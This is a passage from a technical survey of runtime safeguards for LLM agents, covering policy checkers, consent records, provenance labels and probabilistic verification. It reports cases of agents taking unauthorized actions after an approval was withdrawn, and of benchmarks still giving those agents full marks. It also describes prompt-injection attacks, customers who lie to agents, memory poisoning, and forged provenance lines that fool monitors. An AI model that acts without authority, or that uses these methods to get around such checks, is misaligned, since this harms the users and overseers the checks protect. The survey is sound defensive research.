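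Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. The cancellation gate was right all 161 times it blocked a call, while a gate for baggage charges was right 2 times out of 42. Both gates read the same accurate database, so the baggage gate's errors came from how the rule was written, and a proof like LeanGuard's wouldn't have caught them.

### A customer's word against the record

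Databases are most useful when a customer lies. In one airline task, the customer lies about the timing to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. Agents without the gates handled this correctly in at most 1 of 16 attempts, while agents with them did so in all 16, because the cancellation gate uses the stored booking instead of the conversation.

Unguarded agents are easy to deceive in this way. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated customer that plans its lies around the company's policy. It might claim that it bought insurance or that the airline cancelled the flight. In the airline tasks, it got GPT-4o to take a forbidden action in 70.0% of attempts, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer that asked for the same things without a strategy.

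Newer models are still vulnerable, and database checks don't solve the problem. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu et al., 2026), a simulated customer pressured six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, to take actions that the shop's policy explicitly forbids. The average failure rate was 39%. Deterministic checks over the tool call, the database and earlier tool results reduced it to 31%. The rate also counts conversations in which the agent refused the forbidden request but failed to provide a legitimate alternative, so it overstates how often the customer's lies worked.

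The checks miss violations that show up only in the dialogue. A table records whether a customer has insurance, so a checker can ignore what the customer says about it. But the simulated customers also claim that another agent has already approved the request, that a relative gave verbal permission, or that the shop's record is out of date. If no table records verbal permissions, the checker has to either refuse everyone who claims to have one or let the agent decide whom to believe.

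The claim about an outdated record is the hardest to deal with, because it may be true. A customer who returned a kettle that nobody at the warehouse scanned will say much the same as a customer who is lying. None of these benchmarks can measure how often records are wrong in this way, because their simulations contain no facts outside the database for it to get wrong. The results therefore show how well checks work when the records are right.

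The silent failures that Reddy and colleagues counted show one way records go wrong. Each left a false entry that a later check would treat as authoritative. If an agent wrongly upgrades a booking to business class on Monday, a gate that calculates free bags from the cabin class will allow too many on Tuesday. Checking every write prevents some of this damage, but it can't detect false entries that were already in the database.

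### How a "yes" becomes a record

Many policies require the customer's agreement, which the checker needs as a record. In LeanGuard, the host records a proposal with the exact action, its arguments, the resource, the database revision and the details shown to the customer. A confirmation counts only if it matches this proposal and has not been used or revoked. A "yes" to one exchange therefore can't authorize a different exchange, or the same one twice.

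Sankar and colleagues had a language model judge whether the executed calls broke the benchmark's written policy. It flagged 88 conversations in which LeanGuard had explained its refusals. These contained 97 disputed calls, all of which LeanGuard had allowed. An audit found several causes for the disputed calls.

The judge was sometimes wrong. In 22 calls it lacked facts about roaming, bills or reservations that LeanGuard had read from the database. For example, LeanGuard had allowed 18 roaming activations because the simulator reported that the phone line was abroad. The judge also objected 14 times to the order in which the agent handled the customer's requests, but the written policy doesn't regulate that order.

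In other cases the Lean policy was incomplete. It had no rules against handing a customer to a human too early, and no limit on the total extra data a customer could buy. These are failures of adequacy, and the remedy is to add rules.

The largest group, 38 calls, concerned consent. LeanGuard had a matching, unused confirmation for each call, but the judge read the conversation and concluded that the customer hadn't agreed. The judge was wrong about some of these calls, but in others the confirmation was wrong. In one case, the customer had set a limit on the payment and the recorded confirmation left it out. The published tally doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

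The theorem guarantees that the record exists and that nobody has used it before, but it doesn't cover the step from conversation to record. Proving that step correct would require a formal definition of when a sentence such as "fine, if it's under 50 euros" counts as agreement to a particular exchange at a particular price, and nobody has one. In the τ²-bench trials, a separate language model stood in for the confirmation screen. It read the proposal and the conversation and judged whether the customer had confirmed, so the verified checker relied on a language model for one of its most important facts.

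A fixed rule for detecting consent is easier to inspect but cruder. *POLAR* (2026), a system that looks for risky chains of tool calls, searches the customer's last three messages for words that signal agreement. Its list includes "ok" and "please", so a customer who writes "please show me the total first" might appear to have agreed. In English, a negation before the word cancels the match, but the Korean version doesn't yet handle negation, so it may count a refusal as consent.

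A button that the agent can't press avoids interpretation altogether, but users can tire of pressing it. Li (2026) notes in *Options, Not Clicks* that users who get too many prompts choose "always allow" for a whole tool, which authorizes later, riskier actions without asking them again. Li's alternative, ConLeash, offers limited permissions and asks again only when a call exceeds the limits. In a study with 16 people, participants chose limited permissions 3.5 times as often as permissions for a whole tool. An "always allow" record is a problematic input for a checker because the record is genuine, but the user who created it never considered the action it now permits.

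The software may also execute something other than what the person approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval didn't cover what the software did. One product displayed a command without some of its arguments, and another installed a different version of a plug-in from the one approved, under the same name. Most of the advisories concern a single product, so they show what can go wrong but not how often it does.

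### Facts that change before the action

In the other five advisories, the approval was right when the person gave it, but what they had approved changed before the software acted. For example, someone rewrote an approved script, and the software ran the new version. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. LeanGuard takes its snapshot before the tool runs, so another program could change the order in between unless the database prevents it. LeanGuard's policy for sensitive actions in DTap requires a confirmation no more than ten minutes old, which limits how stale the approval can be but doesn't rule out a change within those ten minutes.

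Opportunities for such failures are common. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it were unchanged. The study used GPT-4o, but the count depends on the tasks and would be much the same for a newer model.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the change does occur. They told ten browser agents to buy a ticket if it cost at most 600 dollars. The page raised the price from 500 to 700 dollars while each agent was deciding, and all ten agents failed.

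The obvious remedy is to check again just before acting. Jiang and colleagues added a monitor to one agent that records every relevant change to the page and cancels the action if it finds any. It stopped the failure in all 14 test cases, but a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the last check and the click. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into single calls, which cut the average gap from 1.7 to 0.07 seconds. These are large reductions, since planning can take an agent ten seconds or more. An attacker would have trouble timing a change to fall within such a short gap, but when many agents share the same data, ordinary traffic can change it during the gap by accident.

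In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team with a spending limit has spent 9 credits. Two agents each ask to spend one more, and both requests pass because both checks read a total of 9. Spending reaches 11, which is over the limit, although each check was correct for the number it read. A slow human reviewer lengthens the time between the check and the spending. If another request goes through while one waits for approval, the approval is based on an outdated budget, so the checker must test the request again when the reviewer answers.

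Such a retest has to check the right facts. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a demonstration in which one session read a file and queued a change for approval, and another session then saved a newer version. When the first change was approved, the software rechecked the requester, the file, the type of operation and whether the permission was current. Everything matched, and the software overwrote the newer version because it never checked which version the first session had read.

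Santos-Grueiro measured how models behave when an approval is withdrawn during a task. In three original tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, the approval was withdrawn just before the agent's first write. Four of the five models made the unauthorized change in all three tasks, and they still received full marks because the benchmark checks only the final state of the database. In a larger study, agents worked through 36 cases in which an approval or another necessary condition changed along the way. GPT-5.6 completed 25 of them without authority when it received no notice of the change, and 1 when it did. Notices helped the weaker models less, and they cannot help if the change comes after the agent's last check.

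Santos-Grueiro's solution is for the service that makes the change to check authority in the same indivisible step as the write. The service must also test the right combination of facts. Suppose approval 3 was for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves on to version 8, and somebody issues approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. A careless checker asks whether any approval is live (yes, number 3) and whether any approval is for the current version (yes, number 4). It allows the change, although nobody's live approval covers version 8. The difference is the order of the quantifiers:

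careless: for every test k, some approval J passes k
correct: some approval J passes every test k

With this design, the adapter for LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, refused 28 writes that LangChain's own approval mechanism had carried out without authority. Santos-Grueiro verified a model of the design in Lean, but the proofs assume that the services issuing approvals and version numbers do so honestly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that also rejects outdated permissions by comparing version numbers, and its guarantee depends on accurate current records. Neither design can catch the error in the kettle's status, which is false even if the checker reads it at the moment of the refund.

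In Santos-Grueiro's measurements, checking at the last moment took less than a millisecond longer than a direct check, but it can block a lot of work. When sixteen workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and the other fifteen had to start again because the first write had changed the record version that their approvals depended on. In another test, each approval depended on the whole ticket, and the service refused several writes because somebody had changed a field that the agent had never read. Tying approvals to fewer fields would avoid these refusals, but the designer would have to know in advance which fields matter.

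## Labels that say where data came from

A check against a database works when a table holds the relevant fact, but for much of what an agent reads, no such table exists. If a vendor sends a document and an employee asks the agent to summarize it, no record shows whether the document can be trusted. The software can often establish where the document came from, though, and information-flow safeguards use this information. They tag data with provenance labels, which record its origin or sensitivity, and carry the labels along as the agent copies, summarizes and acts on the data. The technique is still mostly confined to research. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found trust labels in none of 21 production agent systems.

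### How FORGE blocks an outgoing email

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, a checker that applies Datalog rules to a record of what the agent has read and done. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The rule against this is:

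Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)

In Datalog, the part before ":-" holds whenever everything after it holds. FORGE therefore blocks an action that sends something outside the company, may have been influenced by untrusted input, and may carry sensitive data. An outgoing email that depends only on public documents doesn't meet all three conditions, so it goes through.

FORGE stores each message, tool call and tool result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. These links form the event graph. FORGE links each message from the language model to every message in the model's history, because it treats the model as a black box and can't tell which of them mattered. Two rules then spread the "tainted" label:

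Tainted(x) :- UntrustedInput(x)

Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y)

Untrusted input is tainted, and so is anything that depends on a tainted event, over any number of steps. Two rules of the same form spread HasSecret from sensitive inputs. In the vendor example, they produce these labels:

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | The user asks for a summary | No | No |
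| v2 | The agent requests the vendor's document | No | No |
| v3 | The file system returns the document | Yes, base label | No |
| v4 | The agent requests an internal file | Yes, from v3 | No |
| v5 | The file system returns the internal file | Yes, from v4 | Yes, base label |
| v6 | The agent tries to email an outsider | Yes, from v3 and v5 | Yes, from v5 |

FORGE blocks the email at v6 because it has both labels and an outside recipient, even if the planted instruction has completely fooled the agent.

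### Base labels and missing links

UntrustedInput(v3) and SensitiveInput(v5) are base labels, which FORGE takes as given rather than deriving from rules. In one experiment, a file was labeled untrusted if it had a certain path, and each file had one of four classification levels. If a colleague had saved the vendor's document in an internal folder, v3 would have no label, and FORGE would allow the email to be sent.

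A missing label is easy to overlook because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. This kind of policy allows every action unless it derives a denial, so a missing label has the same effect as a finding that the document is safe. LeanGuard, by contrast, fails closed. Developers can get the same behavior from FORGE by writing rules that require a positive fact, such as a recorded approval, but the rule against leaks checks for signs of danger instead.

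FORGE guarantees that no action runs if the policy derives a denial for it. Palumbo and colleagues state two conditions for this guarantee. Complete mediation means that FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers before it takes effect. This condition fails if, for example, the agent's code writes directly to a network socket, which FORGE doesn't monitor. Faithful observation means that the facts supplied to the policy correctly describe the relevant events, dependencies, actions and identities.

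One missing link can break faithful observation. If the graph lacks the link from v5 to v6, the email is still tainted, but no path connects it to the internal file, so HasSecret(v6) no longer holds and FORGE sends the data. Losing the link from v3 to v6 would do no harm here, because the taint also arrives through v4 and v5. Extra links only cause extra refusals. Palumbo and colleagues note that a link can be lost when a program starts several tasks at once and FORGE checks an action before it has recorded all of their messages.

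Like LeanGuard's condition on its database, faithful observation is weaker than fidelity, because it concerns only what happened inside the agent's system. FORGE's airline policy, for example, allows a cancellation if the ticket is in business class, the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or the customer has insurance and gives a covered reason, such as illness. Most of this information is in the booking record, but the reason comes from what the customer says in the chat. If an insured customer falsely claims to be ill, FORGE correctly records that she said so, and the cancellation goes through. The policy's test for consent is also looser than LeanGuard's, because a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation counts, even if it doesn't concern a particular reservation.

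These rules still raised average success across three models on τ²-bench, from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. These tests, like the earlier ones on this benchmark, can't measure how often a stated reason is false.

### What FORGE's labels cost on AgentDojo

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE against prompt injection with a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. Each setup ran five times on 97 tasks without an attack and 949 with one. All four setups in the table repeat the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results, a simple defense that comes with the benchmark.

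| Added safeguard | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the allowed tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE with a policy taken from Fides | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

The provenance policy cut the rate of successful attacks to 0.9%, but without an attack the agent completed 21 percentage points fewer tasks. The 0.9% overstates the harm, because in 33 of those 43 runs FORGE had blocked the attempt and the benchmark still counted it as a success. In the other 10, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which FORGE doesn't check. The test used the benchmark's standard attack and an old model, GPT-4o, so the results are better evidence about the tradeoff between policies than about how FORGE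 would hold up against a determined attacker today.

The two FORGE policies differ mainly in how finely they apply labels. The stricter one, from a Microsoft system called Fides, blocks any consequential call once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. The provenance policy checks individual arguments. After reading an untrusted document, the agent may still send an email if the address appears in the user's request or in a list the operator maintains. This allows many legitimate tasks that the stricter policy would block, but it also makes the guarantee depend on the operator's list.

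### CaMeL, Fides and PACE

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one language model turns the user's request into a plan, written in a restricted form of Python, before seeing any untrusted text. An interpreter runs the plan. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and returns values to the plan. An instruction planted in that material can therefore change a value but can't add a step. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, and policies written as Python functions check these tags before each tool call.

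Somebody has to decide which sources count as trusted. To test CaMeL on a new benchmark, *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) set trust labels for individual fields in each tool's results. It then required control arguments, such as a recipient or an amount, to come from trusted fields.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how CaMeL spreads its labels. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs. For example, a plan might first set "rich" to true and reset it to false only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset doesn't run, so "rich" keeps its public label even though it now reveals that the balance isn't low. A later step can then send an email depending on its value. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, acknowledges that it inherits this weakness. It also allows untrusted data to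 determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

Fides uses a more explicit algebra of labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data an integrity label, T for trusted or U for untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as the set of people who may read it. When data is combined, the result is trusted only if every part is, and only people who could read every part may read it. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D another, only B and C may read a summary of both. A consequential call with tool label ℓ₀ and argument labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ runs only if

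ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

where ⊔ combines labels in this way. The first labels come from the tools. In Costa and colleagues' example, results from a company database are trusted and confidential, while results from a public web search are untrusted and public.

A language model's output inherits the labels of everything in its context, so one untrusted email would normally block all later consequential calls. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. The planning model can then forward an email without reading it. To learn something about the hidden text, it can ask an isolated model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as yes or no. A policy may let a yes-or-no answer influence an action because it carries only one bit, but that bit can still do harm if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

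With suitable policies, Fides stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, and with GPT-4o it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same kind of enforcement. Palumbo and colleagues applied Fides's policy to AgentDojo's standard agent, without the planner that hides untrusted text, so the 33.2% in the table above isn't a fair measure of Fides as a whole.

Costa and colleagues prove a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. If the same sequence of calls runs on two sets of stored data that differ only in their secrets, the public parts must end up identical. This rules out copying a secret to a public place, but it does not prevent an observer from inferring information from which calls the agent chooses to make. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger property too restrictive for practical use.

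*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs two checks on each call. The first, path confinement, searches a graph of data and operations for paths from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect, and finds the lowest-weight set of links whose removal would break every path. Removing those links usually means blocking the call. The second, effect verification, compares what the call would do with permissions derived from the user's authenticated request, including limits on the operation, the resource and the budget. The deployment assigns the origin labels and treats anything from a tool result, web page, memory record or third-party skill as untrusted.

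Li and colleagues describe two configurations, PACE-C and PACE-P, and their theorems apply in full only to PACE-C, the certified one. In PACE-C, any action that runs must respect the cut and pass effect verification. All the experiments used the more permissive PACE-P. If path confinement blocks a call but effect verification approves it, PACE-P can let the original call run, and the guarantee about paths then doesn't hold for that call. PACE-P can also apply predefined repairs to a call without rechecking the result, and release some low-impact calls that fail the authorization or budget check.

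Li and colleagues report results for PACE-P but not for PACE-C. On AgentDojo with a GPT-5.6 model, PACE-P reduced the success of the most effective group of attacks from 100% to 8.1%, while task completion fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. In a separate test on a subset of cases with a Qwen model, path confinement alone and the full PACE-P both stopped all the AgentDojo attacks, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6% with path confinement alone and to 67.2% with PACE-P. PACE-C can't restore blocked calls, so it would probably complete about as few tasks as path confinement alone.

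| System | Who assigns the first labels | How labels spread | Guarantee, if its conditions hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Operator and policy author | Each event inherits labels from every event it may depend on | No action runs if the policy derives a denial |
| CaMeL | Developer who connects the tools | The interpreter follows values through the plan | Untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, but no theorem covers the label tracking |
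| Fides | Developer, through the tools' metadata | Model output inherits the labels of its whole context | No direct copying of secrets to public places |
| PACE-C | Deployment, with all tool results untrusted | Through the declared inputs and outputs of tools | No recorded path from untrusted or protected data to a harmful effect stays open |

Labels are hardest to track when data passes through a language model. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) notes that a model may paraphrase or translate an attacker's text, or use it only to decide which tool to call, which leaves no copied text to trace. FORGE and Fides therefore treat everything in the context as having influenced the output, which leads to many refusals. PACE instead matches values, so it recognizes a protected value that the agent copied or put into a common encoding, but it can miss a paraphrase.

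Li and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rest on premises that no automatic check confirms, including the source labels. The program that verifies a PACE certificate uses the same label rules as the program that produced it, so both will accept the same wrong label.

### A false account number with a correct label

A correct label shows only where a value came from, and a trusted source can supply a false value. Imagine that the kettle shop's agent also pays suppliers, and the manager asks it to pay 1,800 euros to Keller, which makes heating elements. The shop keeps a register of suppliers' bank accounts. Keller's real account number ends in 2031, but last month a caller pretending to work for Keller persuaded a clerk to change the entry to a number ending in 7754. The clerk had permission to edit the register, so the caller didn't have to break into it.

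The agent looks up Keller and proposes a payment to 7754. FORGE's provenance policy requires the destination to appear in the user's request or in a record that the operator maintains, and the register is such a record. In Fides, the manager's request and the register both have the label T, and T ⊔ T = T, so Fides allows the payment. The payment also satisfies a CaMeL policy that requires the account number to come from a trusted field. The shop pays the fraudster 1,800 euros, even though every label is correct, no untrusted text has influenced the payment, and no secret has leaked.

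Each of the three policies would have given the same verdict for the account ending in 2031, so none of them can distinguish the two cases. PACE-C would block the payment because the register is a tool and PACE treats all tool results as untrusted, but it would block a payment to the right account for the same reason.

If the shop relabeled the whole register as untrusted, its agent could not pay anyone whose account number it had to look up. Finer labels help a little more. Costa and colleagues mention integrity labels that list everyone who could have written a piece of data, so a rule could accept only account numbers that the finance director alone can edit. This would protect the shop if someone deceived a clerk, but not if they deceived the finance director.

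A false value can make a safeguard block the right action. FORGE has a rule for requests such as "delete the largest file", where the user describes the target without naming it. The policy recomputes which file is largest from the listing that a tool returned, and stops the agent from deleting any other. If the listing gives a wrong size for one file, the policy may block the agent from deleting the file that is really the largest and allow it to delete only a smaller one.

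The opposite error is rejecting a true statement because it comes from an untrusted source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) tested an agent memory that gives little weight to claims from the web. The memory resisted a planted false claim that a software project had moved to a different database. But when a correct update arrived through the same channel, it kept the outdated answer, while a simpler memory without the protection gave the correct one.

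### Tests with wrong labels

Some systems read a label from the data itself, so an attacker can write the label. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares a message's stated origin to an email header, which anyone can forge. To check the stated origin, the receiver needs evidence from outside the message, such as a digital signature that ties the content to its sender.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) measured the effect of such a forgery on a monitor that worked out provenance from the recorded text of each run. A planted line, formatted like genuine structured data, reversed the monitor's verdict to "known" in 94% of 403 flagged runs in banking tasks and 99% of 203 in office tasks. The same claim in ordinary prose had no effect. A stricter way of establishing provenance reduced all these rates to zero, and the monitor still detected as many genuine problems as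 before. Developers who know about this particular failure can apparently prevent it with little downside, though the test covered only four ways of writing the planted line.

A trusted tool can also give untrusted content a better label than it should have. An attacker might place a false statement in a document that a company's search tool later returns. If the statement takes on the tool's trusted label, the label no longer shows where the statement came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that sending a false claim through a trusted tool restored the attack's success rate to 100%, even though the memory blocked the same claim when it came directly from the web. When the label was based on the content's original source, the rate fell to zero. The paper treats tracking the original source through every trusted tool as a requirement, but leaves building it to future work.

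*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested the same weakness with three models. One design labeled each memory by its apparent source and treated it as trusted when the source was unclear. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time if the agent had first summarized the malicious text, and 74% if a trusted tool had repeated it. A second design treated unclear cases as untrusted. This stopped the attacks through summaries, but those through trusted tools still succeeded 74% of the time, and every legitimate action whose origin was unclear was blocked. A third design permanently attached the original source's label, which stopped all the attacks without blocking legitimate actions, but it still requires someone to label that source correctly.

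### Tests with false values that the policy permits

Garby and colleagues provide the clearest test of false data from a source the user has authorized. They built an agent on a programming language whose label tracking they proved sound in Lean. The proof covers the indirect leaks that CaMeL misses. The agent can also "endorse" untrusted data, which means explicitly treating it as trusted. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

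Both successes came from the same pair of task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorses the file, as the task requires, and pays the attacker. The success rate of two in 1,296 is low partly because most of the other attacks tried to make the agent do something unrelated to its task. By Garby and colleagues' count, about two-thirds of the task and attack pairs would fail simply because the agent makes its plan before it reads anything untrusted. The successful pair ran only three times with each model, and it worked twice with GPT-5.2.

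Garby and colleagues reply that such an attack is outside the scope of information-flow control, because stopping it would require judging whether the file's contents are suspicious. They note that CaMeL's developers excluded the same case from their threat model. Garby and colleagues' agent blocks the attack when it cannot endorse, but it then fails three of the benchmark's sixteen tasks, because those require acting on what a file says. CaMeL's policy checks, which were stricter in general, blocked every attack in Garby and colleagues' runs. However, they cut the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed to 37.5%, about half the share it completed without them.

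*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) discusses a similar problem with restricted answers. Its agent can't read untrusted parts of a web page, but it can ask a separate model whether, for example, a username is "stefan01", and the answer must be yes or no. An attacker who chooses a misleading username might cause a false "yes", which has the correct type and contains no instruction. The paper describes this as a known limitation of defenses that protect an agent's plan, and suggests adding policies like those of CaMeL and Fides. Such policies could stop the agent from relying on the username, but they couldn't determine whose username it was.

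Palumbo and colleagues report a case in which the data was accurate but the policy was incomplete. A user asked for the highest-rated hotel in Paris below a maximum price for certain dates. The attacker instructed the agent to book the most expensive hotel for the same dates. In three runs without the repeated user request, FORGE allowed the booking because the hotel was in the trusted catalogue and the policy had no rule about prices or ratings. They call this a gap in the policy's coverage, and FORGE's stated guarantee excludes unsafe actions that the policy permits. A price rule would block this booking, provided the catalogue has the right price.

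These replies seem fair, since the designers set out to stop attackers from giving agents orders. But *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) observes that an agent must read data to make decisions, so false data can mislead it even if it never mistakes the data for a command. A company that uses one of these systems to protect payments therefore needs a separate way to verify account numbers, such as calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.

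## Facts supplied by classifiers and language models

Many of the facts that policies need can't be checked with an authoritative source, the way a supplier's account number can be checked by phone. A rule may depend on whether a hotel suits a family, whether a file contains personal data, or whether a payee came from the user's request or from text that an attacker planted. Designers often have a classifier or a language model answer such questions by choosing from a few fixed values. The checker then applies the rule exactly, using the answer as it would use a database entry, even though the answer is a judgment that is usually but not always right.

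### How ActGov verifies rules over a model's answers

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes a checker that works this way. The checker represents each tool call as a set of records, each with a few possible values. Ordinary software computes most of the records, such as whether the tool sends data outside the company. A language model helps fill in the others, including the provenance of each argument, which has six possible values such as "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown". The checker runs a call only if the task's permissions cover it and no rule over the records blocks it.

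Suppose the kettle shop's manager asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from Keller, the supplier of heating elements. The mailbox contains the real invoice and a forged notice with a new account number, and the agent proposes paying the new account. If the language model classifies the new number as untrusted injected content, a rule denies the payment. If the model classifies it as a "trusted task artifact", that rule doesn't apply and the shop may pay the forger.

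Before deployment, a language model drafts the rules, people review them, and a solver called Z3 tests them against a list of safety assertions. A solver searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, in this case:

∃ r, v: Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Assertion(r, v)

Here r is a combination of record values and v is a verdict. If Z3 finds a solution, the policy can reach a verdict that breaks the assertion, and the developers revise the rules. If Z3 proves there is no solution, no combination of record values leads to such a verdict, including combinations that never came up in testing. For example, an assertion might be that ActGov never allows a payment whose payee has the value "untrusted injected content".

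The result covers the rules and the listed assertions, but not the step from the forged notice to the record. Fidelity for Keller's account number therefore depends on the language model. Eight of the 19 published rules, including the rule against untrusted targets, use at least one record that a language model helps fill.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a model makes fewer mistakes when it only picks from fixed values and a deterministic program makes the decision. This rules out some failures, because planted text can't rewrite a rule or invent a new verdict. But a single wrong choice between "trusted" and "untrusted" is enough to release the payment. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the model fills in a record incorrectly.

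The ActGov paper does report the whole system's performance with four models on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer AgentDyn. In AgentDyn, agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. The table gives the range of results across the models, without and with ActGov.

| Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
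| AgentDojo | 3.1–6.9% → 0% | 65.3–87.8% → 61.2–75.5% | 69.0–85.7% → 60.6–71.3% |
| AgentDyn | 3.6–11.1% → 0.4–0.7% | 46.7–76.7% → 43.3–66.7% | 41.4–72.9% → 34.3–58.6% |

The 0.7% on AgentDyn represents two successful attacks out of about 280. ActGov also completed far more tasks on AgentDyn than its competitors. When there was no attack, Progent completed at most 21.7% of the tasks and CaMeL completed none. But the attacks came with the benchmarks, so they weren't designed to mislead the model that fills in the records. Few of them worked even without a defense.

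The policies are also tailored to the benchmark on which the developers refined them. When Zhang and colleagues applied the AgentDojo policy to AgentDyn, it stopped every attack. But when there was no attack, one model completed 10.0% of tasks under that policy, compared with 60.0% under the policy made for AgentDyn.

### A hotel rating that counts as true by agreement

The travel contract in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* also depends on a language model's judgment, but the family and the agency openly agreed to this when they signed. They agreed to accept the hotel ratings of an appointed expert, in this case a model with a fixed prompt. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a human reviewer could also fill the role. Commercial contracts sometimes name an independent valuer for a similar purpose.

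This settles what the agency has to deliver. The agency can't substitute its own opinion of a hotel, and the family can't refuse to pay for a hotel rated 8 because they disliked the lobby. Neither side can ask again in the hope of a different rating, since the first one stays on record. The record "8" means precisely that the agreed procedure returned 8 for this evidence. It is faithful as long as the Airlock consulted the right model and stored its answer correctly.

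The hotel may still be dirty or noisy, or look different from its photos. Ciliberto and colleagues treat this as a question of adequacy. If the family wanted only hotels that the appointed model rates at 7 or more, adequacy is trivial. If they wanted a decent place to sleep, adequacy requires that every hotel the model rates that highly be decent, and nobody can prove that a language model's ratings guarantee this.

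Hotels write their own descriptions, and Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an owner could word one to win a high rating. They suggest that the parties test a proposed expert on borderline and adversarial examples, specify which evidence it receives, and state when new evidence reopens a verdict. The researchers have not tested how well these precautions work.

### Combining uncertain answers

An action often depends on several judgments. Suppose that before paying a deposit, the checker needs models to confirm that the hotel suits the family, that an attached document covers the right dates, and that the request for the deposit comes from the hotel. The models are wrong 2%, 3% and 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

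1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.059

or 5.9%. If the errors may depend on each other in any way, the probability lies between the largest of the three rates and their sum:

3% ≤ P(at least one error) ≤ 6%

In 1,000 bookings, the three models make 20, 30 and 10 errors. The number of affected bookings ranges from 30, if the other two models err only on bookings that the second model also gets wrong, to 60, if no two errors fall on the same booking. Some errors only cause a needless refusal, so to bound the number of wrong payments, a developer should use the rate at which each model answers "yes" when the truth is "no".

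Assuming that failures are independent gives nearly the worst-case risk in this example, but it can greatly underestimate the risk when harm requires several failures at once. Suppose a redaction tool misses personal data in 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, data would remain in 1% of cases. But a tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure could be 10%.

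*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of reasoning into a checker that uses Datalog. Each uncertain fact has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. The bounds can come from a calibrated classifier, or from testing a tool on labeled examples and calculating a confidence limit for its failure rate. The checker follows the agent's actions to work out which combinations of facts would violate the policy.

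In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B, and sends the combined file to a vendor. A classifier gives file A a 90% chance of being sensitive and file B a 20% chance, and redaction fails 10% of the time. The combined file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive:

independent: 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.272
worst case: min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.20 = 0.30

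In the worst case, redaction fails only on sensitive files, and never when B is sensitive too. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one if it used the worst-case calculation, but allow it if it assumed independence.

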